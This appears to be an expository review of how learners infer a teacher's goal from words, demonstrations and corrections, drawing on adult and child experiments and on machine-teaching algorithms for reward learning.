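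A system can also tell the user what it has inferred and let her correct that directly. Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas (2026) did this in *From Weights to Words* for preferences inferred from people's choices. Choices are ambiguous, as edits and pushes are, because the options differ in many ways at once. Their method describes the inferred preferences in ordinary language, and people can edit the descriptions. In experiments with 450 people judging moral dilemmas and 449 choosing films, these edits improved predictions of choices not used to fit the model.

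## When do adults learn more from being told than from being shown?

A person teaching another person, like someone teaching a robot, can describe what they want or demonstrate it. Experiments can compare the two methods directly because researchers choose the rule the teacher has to convey and can then check how much of it the learner has understood.

### A game with hidden points

In *Show or tell?* (Sumers, Ho and colleagues, 2023), 416 people played an online game in pairs. The learner had eight seconds to move a character around a screen and collect shapes. Each shape was blue or pink, square or triangular, and solid or hollow, so there were eight kinds. Some kinds were worth +1 and the rest −1. Only the teacher could see these values, but the learner had to collect the shapes.

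After each round, some teachers typed messages to their learner, who couldn't reply. Other teachers replayed the round while the learner watched. After ten rounds, the learner had to say what each of the eight kinds was worth.

The simplest rules depended on one feature, such as colour. Intermediate rules combined two features; one teacher described such a rule as "filled pink shapes and hollow blue shapes". The hardest rules involved all three features. On a standard measure of a rule's length when written as a logical formula, the three levels score 1, 4 and 6.

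Messages worked better than demonstrations overall, and their advantage grew with the complexity of the rule. The study reports regression coefficients of 0.38 for the advantage of messages and 0.11 for the change in that advantage with complexity. These are easier to interpret as odds, the chance of a correct answer divided by the chance of an incorrect one.

| Rule | Complexity | Odds of a correct answer with messages, compared with demonstrations |
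|---|---|---|
| One feature | 1 | 1.2 times as high |
| Two features | 4 | 2.3 times as high |
| Three features | 6 | 3.6 times as high |

If learners who watch demonstrations get four of the eight questions right, learners who receive messages would get about 4.3 right for a one-feature rule and 6.3 for a three-feature rule. These figures are approximate because they come from a line fitted to all three levels of rule complexity.

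Learners who watched demonstrations also tended to infer a simpler rule than the true one. If the teacher collects mostly triangles, for example, the learner may conclude that all triangles are good and nothing else is. The inferred rules were about half a point simpler, on the scale of 1 to 6, after demonstrations than after messages, though the evidence for this difference is weak (p = 0.045). Some teachers may also have simplified a hard rule on purpose, because a rough version was enough to score well.

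### When the teacher can't see what the learner sees

Sumers and colleagues suspected that messages worked because teachers could name the features that mattered. In a second experiment, with 568 people and only the two easier levels, they hid the objects' features from some of the teachers. These teachers could see where the good and bad objects were, but not whether they were pink or blue.

When the features were hidden, teachers who typed could no longer state the rule. They wrote messages such as "top left the top 2 are negative", which identify particular objects but not what they have in common. They sent more text than teachers who could see the features, but their learners understood less. If hiding the features made no difference to learners who watched demonstrations, the regression implies that it cut the odds of a correct answer to about a quarter for learners who read messages,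 which would lower an 80% chance of answering correctly to about 50%. Over ten rounds, hiding the features lowered the scores of pairs who used messages by about 17 points more than those of pairs who used demonstrations. For comparison, learners in the first experiment averaged 3.3 points in their last round.

Hiding the features from teachers hardly affected demonstrations, because most teachers just collected as many points as they could, and they didn't need to know what the good objects looked like to the learner to do that. But for two-feature rules, learners who watched did poorly whether or not their teacher could see the features. Only pairs who could talk about the features did well.

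When teachers demonstrated two-feature rules, they found the game easy but learners found it difficult. Someone who demonstrates a task may not realise how much she has left the learner to work out.

An earlier version of the game, in *Show or Tell?* (Sumers, Ho and Griffiths, 2020), gave similar results. Each object had a value between −10 and 10. Circles were good, triangles were worthless and squares were bad, and colour determined how good or bad. The study compared 164 pairs with 111 people who played alone.

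| Who played | Average final score |
|---|---|
| Alone, seeing the values | 168 |
| With messages, teacher sees the features | 100 |
| With demonstrations, teacher sees the features | 98 |
| With demonstrations, teacher doesn't see the features | 105 |
| With messages, teacher doesn't see the features | 59 |
| Alone, seeing only the features | 59 |

When the teacher couldn't see the features, messages were no more useful than having no teacher. When she could, messages and demonstrations led to almost the same score, but learners picked up different things. What each learner valued was estimated from the objects they collected, much as in inverse reinforcement learning. Learners who watched demonstrations were more likely to work out that circles are good. Only learners whose teachers could name the features gave enough weight to the best combination of shape and colour. However, many of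 these teachers described the best objects right away and mentioned only much later, if at all, that triangles were worthless.

These results suggest only that words reduce relevance ambiguity when the teacher and learner share the concepts that the rule depends on, and that examples are safer when they don't. For example, if a robot can recognise electronic devices, its user should tell it to keep the mug away from them. If it can't, the word "electronic" won't help, but guiding its arm around the laptop will at least show it one good path.

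### How much is a point value like a goal?

The point values in these games are a reward function. The learner has to infer which features matter and then act on them in new arrangements, as the robot with the mug does. But the games leave out much of what makes a goal hard to convey.

The teachers knew the exact value of every object, but a person may never have decided how long a detour she would take to protect her laptop. There was no reason behind the shapes' values, so reason ambiguity couldn't arise. Scope ambiguity hardly arose either, because the final questions covered the same eight kinds of shape the learner had been collecting.

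Learners also saw their score after every round, which gave them evidence about the values, and a robot often wouldn't have that evidence. The games are therefore most informative about relevance ambiguity. The 2020 version also provides some evidence about trade-offs, since learners had to work out how much better one circle was than another.

### Telling also passes on mistakes

A teacher who has misunderstood a rule can still explain her mistaken version clearly. In *The First Crank of the Cultural Ratchet*, Chopra, Tessler and Goodman (2019) recruited 224 people to work in pairs. One member of each pair studied 50 pictures of imaginary creatures, some of which belonged to a named species, and then explained the species to the other in an online chat. Both then classified 50 new creatures.

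The partners, who had seen no examples, were on average only 5.3 percentage points less accurate than the teachers. They also took 57 seconds less, partly because the teachers had to click on all 50 pictures.

The partners disagreed with their own teacher on 11.1 of the 50 creatures and with other teachers who had studied the same species on 13.5, so they had learned some mistakes particular to their own teacher. Explanations sometimes failed because the teacher didn't use the obvious word. For example, one teacher described bugs without wings as "like a worm".

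Partners could ask questions in this experiment, and the chats contained more follow-up messages than unprompted explanations. Teachers in the point games got no replies, so those experiments may underestimate how well telling works in normal conversation.

### Teachers with no shared language

People in these experiments already have words for colours and shapes. In *Characterizing tradeoffs between teaching via language and demonstrations in multi-agent systems*, Yu, Goodman and Mu (2023) trained pairs of neural networks to teach each other from scratch, to see whether telling has an advantage without an existing language.

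In each game, every colour and shape had its own reward, which only the teacher network had access to. The student network had to choose the best of three objects. The teacher could send either two examples of good choices or a message of up to ten symbols from an initially meaningless vocabulary of 80.

With three colours and three shapes, examples worked better in games that the networks hadn't trained on. As the number of colours and shapes grew, students given examples did steadily worse, while students given messages did well even with six of each. A message can convey something general, such as which colours are good, whereas two examples cover a smaller fraction of the possible choices as colours and shapes are added.

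The advantage of examples in the easiest game may not apply to people. Three colours and three shapes allow only 36 assignments of rewards, and the networks trained on 80% of them. The pairs that used messages did well on the assignments they had trained on and worse on the rest, which suggests that they had seen too few to develop a general code. People already have a language, and in the 2023 game with human players, messages were at least as good as demonstrations even for the simplest rules.

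Yu and colleagues also varied how much the teacher knew by training on fewer assignments of rewards. When training covered only 5% of the assignments, students that received examples did no better than chance, while students that received messages still did much better than chance. In one such run, the teacher used only two messages, so each must have covered a wide range of situations. However, the teacher and student trained together, so the student also practised on a narrower range of rewards, and the result doesn't reflect only the teacher's competence.

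### Making stone tools

Words seem less likely to help with a physical skill, such as striking a stone at the right angle. Morgan, Uomini and colleagues (2015) tested this in *Experimental evidence for the co-evolution of hominin tool-making teaching and language*, with 184 adults who learned to strike sharp flakes from flint. Each person had five minutes to learn and later taught the next person in a chain. There were five conditions, each allowing everything in the previous one and something more.

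| What the learner had | Chance that a blow produced a usable flake | Total quality of flakes |
|---|---|---|
| The teacher's finished flakes | 3% | 13.0 |
| Also a view of the teacher at work | 4% | 15.7 |
| Also a teacher who could slow down and adjust the learner's grip | 6% | 15.4 |
| Also gestures | 7% | 19.8 |
| Also speech | 10% | 23.6 |

These estimates are for the first learner in each chain, who had a trained teacher. Just watching the teacher added little. Speech helped most, but its benefit faded along the chain, and by the fifth person the conditions were about equal. Advice about the angle of the stone's edge was among the first things lost.

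Researchers disagree about whether speech teaches better than gestures. Morgan and colleagues found strong evidence that it does when they considered six measures together. Cataldo, Migliano and Vinicius (2018) point out in *Speech, stone tool-making and the evolution of language* that speech had no significant advantage on any single measure. These findings can both be true because several small differences in the same direction can add up to strong evidence.

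Morgan and colleagues never tested speech without demonstrations and gestures. Cataldo and colleagues tested speech by itself, in an experiment with 71 people. On average, 19% of the flakes were usable after speech alone, compared with 15% after no instruction, 27% after gestures and 30% after gestures and speech. Speech alone was not significantly better than no instruction on any of four measures. Adding speech to gestures didn't help significantly either, but only 11 people received both.

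Speech may matter more once the teacher has gone. Lombao, Guardiola and Mosquera (2017), in *Teaching to make stone tools*, taught 30 beginners to turn a brick over after each flake and strike the scar left by the last one. They worked first beside an expert, and then alone half an hour later.

| What the beginner had | Flakes made by the taught method, with the expert | Flakes made by the taught method, alone |
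|---|---|---|
| A view of the expert | 6% | 2% |
| Also gestures from the expert | 59% | 5% |
| A view of the expert and spoken teaching | 80% | 53% |

Beginners who had only gestures could follow the method while the expert was there, but they made almost none of their flakes that way afterwards. Lombao and colleagues think that terms such as "percussion platform" helped people understand and remember the method. This fits the results of the point games. A beginner who watches can see every blow without realising that their order matters, and a teacher can tell her that it does. But the name of a part of the stone means little to someone who hasn't seen that part, which may be why speech alone worked so badly.

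The experiments measure how quickly people learn from a teacher, but some of those people would have learned without one. *Early knapping techniques do not necessitate cultural transmission* (Snyder, Reeves and Tennie, 2022) reports that 25 people who didn't know how to make stone tools worked out early techniques by themselves when they had the materials and a puzzle to solve.

### Words and examples together

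Few experiments compare teaching adults with words alone, examples alone, and both. *Sharing visual teaching categories through language* (2023) summarises one by Arseny Moskvichev and colleagues, in which teachers prepared material about a category for students. When teachers could prepare as much as they liked, words and examples worked equally well, and using both worked best. When they could prepare only a little, words were more reliable than examples. Part of the benefit of using both may have come from the amount of material, since teachers produced more when they could use both.

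Language models also appear to benefit from having both instructions and examples. *Do different prompting methods yield a common task representation in language models?* (2025) compared the internal activity that each produces in a model for the same task. The two activate partly overlapping mechanisms, and the resulting representations are more useful together, which may help explain why prompts that contain both often work better.

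It is less clear which job to give to words and which to examples. *A picture is worth 717 words*, which models how people teach categories, assumes that words are best for setting rough limits and examples for finer adjustments. In 2020, Sumers, Ho and Griffiths instead suggested starting with demonstrations to convey the general behaviour and then using words for specific corrections, though they didn't test this order.

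Telling works well for details that are precise and easy to say, such as "Pink circles are the best." The exact point at which a mug is too close to a laptop is hard to put into words, so a few examples on either side of the limit would convey it better.

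## How do children work out what a teacher means?

When an adult shows a one-year-old how to work a lamp, the child has to decide which of the adult's movements matter. Unlike an adult learner, she has no language in which to ask and no good idea of what lessons are for. Developmental psychologists study how children decide this by showing them an action and recording which parts they copy.

### What was she trying to do?

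In *Understanding the Intentions of Others*, Meltzoff (1995) tested whether 18-month-olds copy what an adult does or what she is trying to do. In one task, an adult tried and failed three times to hang a loop on a prong. Children who saw only failed attempts completed the intended acts as often as children who had watched the adult succeed.

A failed attempt also shows which objects go together, so a child might complete the task without thinking about the adult's aim. But the children didn't infer the intended act from a mechanical device's movements, which suggests that it mattered to them that a person was trying.

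The 18-month-olds allowed for the adult's clumsiness, unlike a robot that concludes from spilled coffee that its user wanted a spill.

### Why did she use her head?

In 2002, György Gergely, Harold Bekkering and Ildikó Király had 14-month-olds watch an adult switch on a lamp by touching it with her forehead. Some infants saw her do this with her hands free. Others saw her do it while pretending to be cold and holding a blanket around herself with both hands. A week later, 69% of the infants who had seen free hands touched the lamp with their own heads, compared with 21% of the others.

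The researchers called this *rational imitation*. An adult with free hands could have used them, so an infant might conclude that she had a good reason to use her head. An adult holding a blanket had no such choice. The infants seemed to reduce relevance ambiguity by considering what else the adult could have done, as a robot does in Jeon and colleagues' model. *Rational Imitation in 12-Month-Old Infants* (Schwier, van Maanen and colleagues, 2006) found similar behaviour when an adult moved a toy animal in a particular way, either because a barrier ruled out a simpler way or for no visible reason.

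In 2011, Markus Paulus and colleagues proposed the simpler explanation that infants copy movements that match their own. An infant who leans over a lamp puts her hands on the table for balance, as the adult with free hands did. According to a summary by Heimann, Edorsson and colleagues (2017) in *Thirteen- to Sixteen-Months Old Infants Are Able to Imitate a Novel Act*, infants copied the head touch most when the adult's hands were on the table, even if each hand was holding a ball.

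In *Rethinking ‘Rational Imitation’ in 14-Month-Old Infants* (2012), Beisert, Zmyj and colleagues suspected that the blanket was just distracting. They divided 58 infants into four groups.

| What the infants saw | Infants who used their heads |
|---|---|
| Hands free | 71% |
| Hands holding a blanket | 29% |
| Hands holding a blanket that the adult had already worn for several minutes | 73% |
| Hands free, with two red smiley faces on the table | 53% |

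The third group's result is a problem for rational imitation because the infants had plenty of evidence that the adult couldn't use her hands. She had even played ball without them. The result is also a problem for Paulus's explanation, because her hands weren't on the table. The smiley-face result is weaker evidence for distraction, since 53% was not significantly different from either of the first two results.

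Heimann and colleagues didn't find the original difference. They tested 63 children in two studies, with an average age of nearly 17 months in the first and 13 months in the second. Half the children in the first study and 42% in the second used their heads, and whether they had seen the adult's hands made no significant difference. But the adult never pretended to be cold, so the children may not have understood why she was wrapped in a blanket.

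### When the adult is talking to you

Two of the original researchers later revised their explanation. In *Beyond rational imitation* (2013), Király, Csibra and Gergely point out that the idea of rational imitation could explain either result. Infants who copied the head touch could be said to have assumed that the adult had a good reason for it, and those who didn't could be said to have seen that she had no choice. The idea also didn't explain why infants who used their hands went on to use their heads as well.

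Their new explanation drew on *natural pedagogy*, a theory Gergely Csibra and György Gergely set out in 2009. According to this theory, an infant treats eye contact, the sound of her name and the special way adults talk to babies as signs that she is about to learn something useful. She therefore takes a puzzling action to be part of the lesson. This makes sense because people do many things for reasons a child couldn't work out by herself, such as eating with a fork when using her hands would be easier.

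To test this, Király and colleagues repeated the lamp experiment with 69 infants aged 14 months. When the adult looked at the infants and called their names, 65% copied the head touch if her hands were free and 24% if they weren't. When she ignored the infants and they watched from a play area, the figures were 29% and 44%, not a significant difference.

The infants watched for about the same time in every group, so the adult's signals probably did more than hold their attention. But this doesn't explain why the infants in Beisert and colleagues' study copied so often once the blanket was familiar. Most groups had only 13 to 18 infants, so none of these experiments can settle the dispute.

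The infants also didn't copy the exact movement. Of the 28 who used their heads, only three touched the lamp with their foreheads, while others used their mouths, noses or cheeks. They seem to have learned something like "touch it with your head", which Paulus's explanation doesn't predict. When the adult stopped just short of the lamp and it stayed dark, only one infant in 14 copied her. The infants needed to see what the action was for, even when the adult addressed them.

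Natural pedagogy doesn't make children accept everything they are taught. Király and colleagues cite a study in which infants who already knew an efficient way to use an object didn't adopt a less efficient one. Older children can be less selective. *Pedagogy Does Not Necessarily Constrain Exploration* (Zsoldos and Király, 2025) cites experiments in which children kept to an inefficient method that someone had taught them, although they had seen a person who wasn't teaching use a better one.

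*Teaching in hunter–gatherer infancy* reports natural pedagogy in a hunter-gatherer society, where even some two- and three-year-olds used it with infants. This suggests that it is not just a habit of Western parents.

### Copying steps that do nothing

In 2005, Victoria Horner and Andrew Whiten showed chimpanzees and three- and four-year-old children how to get a reward out of a transparent puzzle box, including some steps that plainly did nothing. *The Social Modulation of Imitation Fidelity in School-Age Children* recounts that the chimpanzees were good at going straight for the reward, but that the children copied the useless steps too. Psychologists call this *over-imitation*.

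In 2007, Derek Lyons and colleagues argued that children over-imitate because they misunderstand how the object works. On this account, when children see an adult deliberately do something to a box, they automatically assume that the action has an effect. In support of this, the researchers found that four-year-olds didn't copy a step that could have worked only if one object affected another without touching it.

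But Király and colleagues cite a 2012 study in which preschoolers copied steps they had already found to be unnecessary. The children seemed to regard the steps as part of the proper way to do the task. What an adult says can encourage such copying. *Imitation in Chinese Preschool Children* describes an experiment in which an adult showed children how to make a necklace, touching each bead to her forehead. The children copied the gesture only when someone told them that everyone there always did it. Wording doesn't always have such a clear effect.

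When an adult demonstrates a step that looks useless, the reason for it is ambiguous. The step may help in a way the child doesn't understand, or it may be a custom that people value for itself. Copying it is sensible in either case, and wastes only a little effort if the adult was being careless.

Over-imitation doesn't depend on teaching. In *Social Learning in the Real-World*, zoo visitors watched someone they took for another visitor open a transparent box and walk away without speaking to them. Most still copied the stranger's useless steps, whatever their age. So natural pedagogy can't be the whole explanation for over-imitation. People don't grow out of it either. In *Is the Cultural Transmission of Irrelevant Tool Actions in Adult Humans*, adults over-imitated more than preschoolers did.

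How much people over-imitate depends on whether they are told or shown what to do. In *The effect of verbal instruction vs modelling on transmission fidelity*, Papa, Cristea and colleagues arranged 120 people in 40 chains, 20 of adults and 20 of children aged six to eight. Each person either watched someone get a reward out of a box or listened to instructions for doing so, and then tried it.

Children repeated more useless steps after instructions than after a demonstration, while adults did the opposite. After instructions, children also repeated more of these steps than adults did, but after a demonstration they repeated fewer. One possible explanation, which the experiment didn't test, is that children assume an adult wouldn't mention a step unless it mattered, while adults are more willing to question what they are told.

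### What a teacher leaves out

A child can also learn from what a teacher doesn't show. In *The Double-edged Sword of Pedagogy* (2011), Bonawitz, Shafto and colleagues explain this with a model that Patrick Shafto, Noah Goodman and Thomas Griffiths went on to publish in full in 2014. It has two parts:

P_learner(h | d) ∝ P_teacher(d | h) · P_learner(h)

P_teacher(d | h) ∝ P_learner(h | d)

Here h is a possible truth about the world, and d is what the teacher shows. The first line is Bayes' rule. The second describes a helpful teacher, who is more likely to show d the more strongly d would lead the learner to believe the truth.

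Suppose a child knows that a toy squeaks and thinks there is a 50% chance that it also lights up. If someone makes it squeak by accident, the child learns nothing about the light.

But suppose a teacher shows her the squeak. If the toy also lit up, the teacher could have shown both functions, which would have made the child certain of the light. Showing only the squeak would have left her belief at 50%. Under the model, the teacher would therefore show both functions two-thirds of the time and only the squeak one-third. If the toy just squeaks, the teacher can show only the squeak. A teacher is thus three times as likely to show only the squeak when the toy has no light, so the child's belief in a light falls to 25%.

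A teacher who expects the child to think this way has even more reason to show both functions, so the child's belief falls to 17% after a second round of reasoning and 12.5% after a third. The listener who heard "some of the cookies" reasoned the same way when he concluded that the speaker hadn't eaten them all.

The child's conclusion depends on how much she trusts the teacher. If she thinks there is a 50% chance that the teacher knows only about the squeak, her belief that there is a light falls to 40% in the first round.

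Bonawitz and colleagues tested the general idea with 85 children aged four to six at a science museum. Their toy, built from coloured pipes, squeaked, lit up, played music and contained a hidden mirror. An adult introduced it in one of four ways and then left the child to play. Every child received the same encouragement to work out what the toy did.

| What the adult did | Different actions the child tried | Play time spent on the squeaker | Other functions found, out of 3 |
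|---|---|---|---|
| Taught the child how to make it squeak | 4.0 | 68% | 0.72 |
| Taught the squeak, then said she had to stop | 5.3 | 53% | 1.30 |
| Made it squeak as if by accident | 5.9 | 38% | 1.20 |
| Only looked at the toy | 6.2 | – | 1.15 |

The second condition is the most revealing because the lesson was the same until the adult broke off. She might have shown more if she had continued, so her silence about other functions no longer meant that there were none.

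In a second experiment with 64 preschoolers, those whom an adult taught directly about the squeak found an average of 0.50 other functions. Those who overheard her teaching another child did not find many more (0.75). Children who watched her make the toy squeak for her own enjoyment found 1.00, and those who overheard her teaching their own parent found 1.31.

This also fits the model, in which a teacher chooses what to show according to what her pupil already knows. A child can assume that another child knows about as much as she does, but a lesson for a parent may leave out what the parent already knows. The children learned about the squeak equally well in both cases, which makes it less likely that they simply paid less attention when the pupil was their parent.

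These results pose a problem for natural pedagogy. In the interrupted and accidental conditions, the adult spoke directly to the children, yet they kept exploring. Children who overheard her teaching another child explored less. Bonawitz and colleagues conclude that eye contact and similar signals are neither necessary nor sufficient for a child to treat a demonstration as teaching. They add that natural pedagogy could still be right about infants, since older children may have learned to recognise teaching in other ways.

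In Zsoldos and Király's experiment with 148 preschoolers, some children discovered one of a toy's four functions themselves. An adult then briefly took the toy away and said, "This is how this toy can be played with!" Other children heard the same words after the adult demonstrated a function. Both groups later spent about half their time on that function, but the children who had discovered it themselves tried 5.75 different actions on average, compared with 4.44 for those who were shown it.

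Under the model, this may be because the adult didn't select a function that the child happened to find, so seeing no other function is only weak evidence about the rest of the toy. The evidence isn't entirely clear, though. In another analysis, children who heard such comments tried fewer actions overall than those who didn't, and the main comparisons found no significant difference in how many other functions the groups discovered.

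### Does anyone correct a child's grammar?

Children learning to talk often say things like "I goed". It isn't obvious how they learn from the sentences they hear that "goed" is wrong, because a word they haven't heard yet could still be correct. Parents could correct them, but psychologists have long disagreed about whether parents do.

In a 1970 study of records of three children's conversations, Roger Brown and Camille Hanlon found that parents approved or disapproved of what a child said mainly according to whether it was true, and paid little attention to grammar. When one child said "He a girl" about her mother, her mother agreed. A child who took this as approval of her grammar would have learned the wrong lesson, because approval doesn't show which feature of a sentence it is about. A push on a robot arm likewise doesn't show which feature of the movement it is meant to correct.

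Later researchers found that parents give less obvious feedback, rephrasing or questioning a child's ungrammatical sentences somewhat more often than her grammatical ones. In 1993, Gary Marcus argued that this feedback was too unreliable to help much. He calculated that a child would have to repeat a sentence more than 85 times to be reasonably sure from her parents' replies that it was ungrammatical.

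An example shows why the number is so high. Suppose a parent rephrases 20% of ungrammatical sentences and 12% of grammatical ones. If the child initially thinks a sentence is equally likely to be grammatical or ungrammatical, one rephrasing raises the probability that it is ungrammatical from 50% to only 62.5%. If the parent doesn't rephrase it, the probability falls to 48%, so the child learns almost nothing.

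Michelle Chouinard and Eve Clark replied in 2003 with an analysis of five children between the ages of two and four, three learning English and two learning French. Adults rephrased the children's mistakes significantly more often than they repeated correct sentences, whether the mistakes were in pronunciation, word choice or grammar. Children sometimes repeated the corrected words, and they objected when the adult had misunderstood them.

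A rephrasing contains more information than Marcus's calculation allows for. If a child says "I goed to the park" and her father says "Oh, you went to the park", she hears two ways to express the same meaning, and the difference between them shows her where the mistake is. But she has to assume that he means the same thing and is offering the usual way to say it, when he might instead be checking a fact.

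Chouinard and Clark's results are good evidence that these children received corrections and noticed them, but they don't show whether children need corrections to learn grammar. Children could also reason from what they don't hear. If adults say "went" hundreds of times and never "goed", that is evidence that "goed" is wrong.

### Learning a rule from the times people break it

A child can learn from a correction that she has broken a rule without learning what the rule is. Suppose she puts a toy truck on a shelf and her teacher says, "That's not allowed." The rule may only forbid her to put toys on the shelf, or it may also forbid her to leave toys there that someone else put on it.

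Shaun Nichols and colleagues proposed in 2016 that people resolve this kind of scope ambiguity with the *size principle*. If several rules fit the examples of violations, the narrowest is the most likely, because a broader rule would probably have produced more varied examples.

For example, suppose the narrow rule forbids four ways of putting a toy on the shelf, and the broad rule also forbids four ways of leaving a toy there. If each violation is equally likely to become an example, a particular example has a probability of 1/4 under the narrow rule and 1/8 under the broad one. After three examples of putting toys on the shelf, the narrow rule is 2³ = 8 times as well supported as the broad one. If the child initially considered the two rules equally likely, her belief in the broad one falls from 50% to 11%.

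In Nichols and colleagues' experiments, adults learned unfamiliar rules from examples of violations. When every example was something a person had done, participants tended to conclude that the rule didn't cover things a person had merely allowed to happen. They interpreted the rule more broadly when the examples included both. This suggests how a child could learn such a distinction, but the experiments didn't test children.

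When children learn words, they pay attention to who selects the examples. Zsoldos and Király describe a study in which a teacher gave the same new name to three identical objects. Children then used the name only for objects of exactly that kind. When children had picked three identical objects themselves, they treated the match as a coincidence and used the name more broadly.

A child who treats corrections as a representative sample of a rule's violations will learn too narrow a rule. An adult usually corrects whatever the child happens to do, so the violations the child hears about depend on her own behaviour as well as the rule. If she has never had the chance to leave someone else's truck on the shelf, the lack of a correction doesn't show that leaving it there is allowed.

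### What the learner has to assume

Each of these inferences relies on an assumption about the adult. Different assumptions reduce different kinds of ambiguity, and a false one can mislead the child.

| What the child assumes | Ambiguity it can reduce | What can happen if it is false |
|---|---|---|
| The adult could have acted differently | Relevance: whether it matters that she used her head | The child copies a method that the adult was forced to use |
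| The adult does each step for a purpose or because it is the custom | Reason: whether a strange step is worth copying | The child preserves the adult's mistakes and habits |
| A rephrasing keeps the child's meaning and improves her words | Reference: which part of the sentence was wrong | The child changes words that were right |
| The adult knows everything relevant and would have shown it | Scope: whether there is more to the toy than the lesson | The child stops looking for other functions |
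| The adult chose examples that represent the rule | Scope: how far the rule extends | The child learns a rule that is too narrow or too broad |

These assumptions do little to resolve trade-off ambiguity. A child may work out that her teacher wants the toy truck off the shelf and still not know whether to interrupt her lunch to move it. The assumptions also do not guarantee that she will do what the teacher means, since children who understand a request can still look for a loophole.

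Preschoolers trust some adults more than others. In the toy experiments, they explored the toy more when the adult was interrupted or seemed unfamiliar with it. But they had no way to tell when an adult who seemed knowledgeable was deliberately showing them only one of its functions, as the experimenters did.

The teacher can prevent some of this harm. Bonawitz and colleagues suggest letting children explore before the lesson if the teacher knows little about the subject. She can also say how much her lesson covers. As *A Diverse and Flexible Teaching Toolkit Facilitates the Human Capacity* points out, a teacher can tell children whether she wants them to copy her exactly or try things for themselves.

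## How should a teacher choose what to show?

The preschoolers who stopped exploring a toy after a lesson were relying on the teacher to have chosen well what to show. *Machine teaching* is the study of how to make that choice when the learner is an algorithm. The teacher knows the goal and looks for the set of signals that takes the least effort to give and still leads the learner to infer that goal, or one close enough.

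Suppose a robot has to learn how close to a laptop it may carry a mug. The table is 100 cm long, the limit is 30 cm, and each example is a distance marked "fine" or "too close". If the distances are random, the robot needs about 200 examples before the gap between the longest distance marked "too close" and the shortest marked "fine" shrinks to 1 cm on average. A robot that can choose which distances to ask about can halve the gap with each question, so it needs seven questions. A teacher who knows the limit needs only two examples, at 29.5 cm and 30.5 cm.

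Sally Goldman and Michael Kearns studied such minimal lessons in 1995. The *teaching dimension* of a set of possible targets is the number of well-chosen examples needed to teach the hardest target in the set. For a single limit on a line, it is two. The lesson is this short only because the robot already assumes there is a single limit. If it had to consider every possible combination of forbidden distances, it would need a separate example for every centimetre.

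### Choosing demonstrations

Demonstrations are harder to choose because one path gives information about several features at once. In *Machine Teaching for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Niekum (2018) look for the fewest demonstrations that let a learner work out how to behave as well as the teacher, even if it doesn't find the teacher's exact reward function.

In their example, a robot crosses a grid of six squares, one of them grey, to reach a corner. One demonstration goes around the grey square, which shows that grey is no better than white, but the two could still be equally bad. A demonstration from a different starting square also avoids the grey square, and it reveals everything the teacher's behaviour could reveal about the two colours. For instance, if the robot crosses three white squares to avoid one grey square, grey must be at least about three times as bad as white.

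An earlier method by Maya Cakmak and Manuel Lopes repeatedly picked the demonstration that removed the most volume from the feasible set. This method can stop too early. If the teacher demonstrates two equally good actions from the same position, the only goals left are those that make the actions exactly equal. With three features, these goals form a flat slice of the feasible set. The slice has no volume, so the method stops, even though many different goals may remain.

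Brown and Niekum instead list the inequalities that a goal must satisfy to make the teacher's behaviour best everywhere, and discard any that the others imply. They then repeatedly pick the demonstration that establishes the most remaining inequalities, until none are left. On 20 random grids with eight features, this took about one second per grid and chose an average of 17.2 examples. The learner chose a wrong action in 0.7% of positions. The most thorough version of the volume method took nearly three hours per grid and stopped after an average of 8.5 examples, and its learner chose a wrong action in 18.6% of positions.

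A teacher who picks the best demonstration at each step may show more demonstrations than necessary. *Optimally Teaching a Linear Behavior Cloning Agent* (2023) shows that finding the smallest set is computationally hard when the learner copies actions. But the set chosen step by step is larger than the smallest one by at most a factor that grows with the logarithm of the number of actions.

### Which kind of signal narrows the goal most?

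Larian and colleagues extend this approach to other kinds of signals. The order they found with five signals held for every budget they tested from one to 20, but not for unlimited signals:

| Signal | Rank with 1 to 20 signals | Rank with unlimited signals |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations | 1 | 3 |
| Comparisons | 2 | 1 |
| Corrections | 3 | 2 |
| Emergency stops | 4 | 4 |

An example shows why the order changes. Suppose the arm can take three paths from the same starting point. Path A is the best. Path B matches A but passes 10 cm closer to the laptop, and path C matches A but passes 10 cm closer to the person. The user wants the mug kept away from both, but she cares more about the person.

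If she demonstrates A, the robot learns that A is at least as good as B and at least as good as C. It can conclude that distance from the laptop and distance from the person are both good, which leaves a quarter of the possible combinations of weights. A single comparison between A and B would leave half, so if she can give only one signal, she should demonstrate.

But however often she demonstrates A, she won't show whether B or C is worse, because the best path doesn't require her to trade one off against the other. Comparing B with C does show this, and leaves only an eighth of the combinations. She could also show it with a correction, by moving the arm from C to B.

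Comparisons can reveal more than corrections because they can also rank paths with different starting points. An emergency stop reveals the least because it only compares continuing along a path with stopping partway.

Larian and colleagues prove that unlimited comparisons leave a smaller feasible set than unlimited signals of any other single kind, as long as some comparison adds information the other kind can't provide. Their ranking of corrections above demonstrations comes from calculations for one small grid, not from a proof.

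The ranking for smaller budgets comes from the same grid, where comparisons had nearly caught up with demonstrations by 15 to 20 signals. Corrections and emergency stops levelled off with much more ambiguity left. The advantage of corrections over demonstrations may therefore never matter to a user who gives a robot 20 signals. Each demonstration also counts as one signal in these budgets, although guiding a robot's arm across a table usually takes more effort than choosing between two paths.

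### What one environment can't teach

More signals don't always help. Suppose the arm is working in a narrow gap between the laptop and the person, where every centimetre it moves away from one brings it a centimetre closer to the other. The user values each centimetre of distance from the laptop at 1 point and each centimetre from the person at 2. Moving the arm a centimetre away from the laptop and towards the person therefore changes the user's score by 1 − 2 = −1 point.

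Suppose another user wants the mug as close as possible to both, with weights of −3 and −2. For her, the same move is worth −3 + 2 = −1. The two users would rank every path in the gap identically, so no number of demonstrations, comparisons or corrections there could distinguish them. They would want opposite things on a wider table, where the arm can move away from both the laptop and the person.

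Larian and colleagues' theorem generalises this. Suppose a second environment offers a difference between paths that no combination of differences in the first can reproduce. Then at least one wrong goal fits every signal the teacher could give in the first environment but conflicts with the right goal in the second. They prove this by finding a change to the weights that doesn't affect the comparison between any two paths in the first environment, then making it large enough to reverse a preference in the second.

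This dependence can be one-sided. In one pair of grids, a goal learned in the first would also work in the second, but not the other way round. Across 200 random layouts, the remaining ambiguity ranged from very little to a lot.

Their algorithm therefore chooses environments first, then the signals to give within them. It lists every inequality that a signal could establish in any of the training environments. It then adds environments one at a time, each time picking the one that covers the most remaining inequalities, and chooses signals within those environments in the same way.

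They ran the algorithm on 50 small grids and 50 grids containing lava, holding out ten of each for testing. For comparison, another teacher gave the same number of signals, chosen at random. The researchers measured *regret*, the true reward that the robot lost compared with the best possible behaviour. In the unseen plain grids, the algorithm led to zero regret with every kind of signal, and in the unseen lava grids, regret was close to zero. Random teaching left more regret in both.

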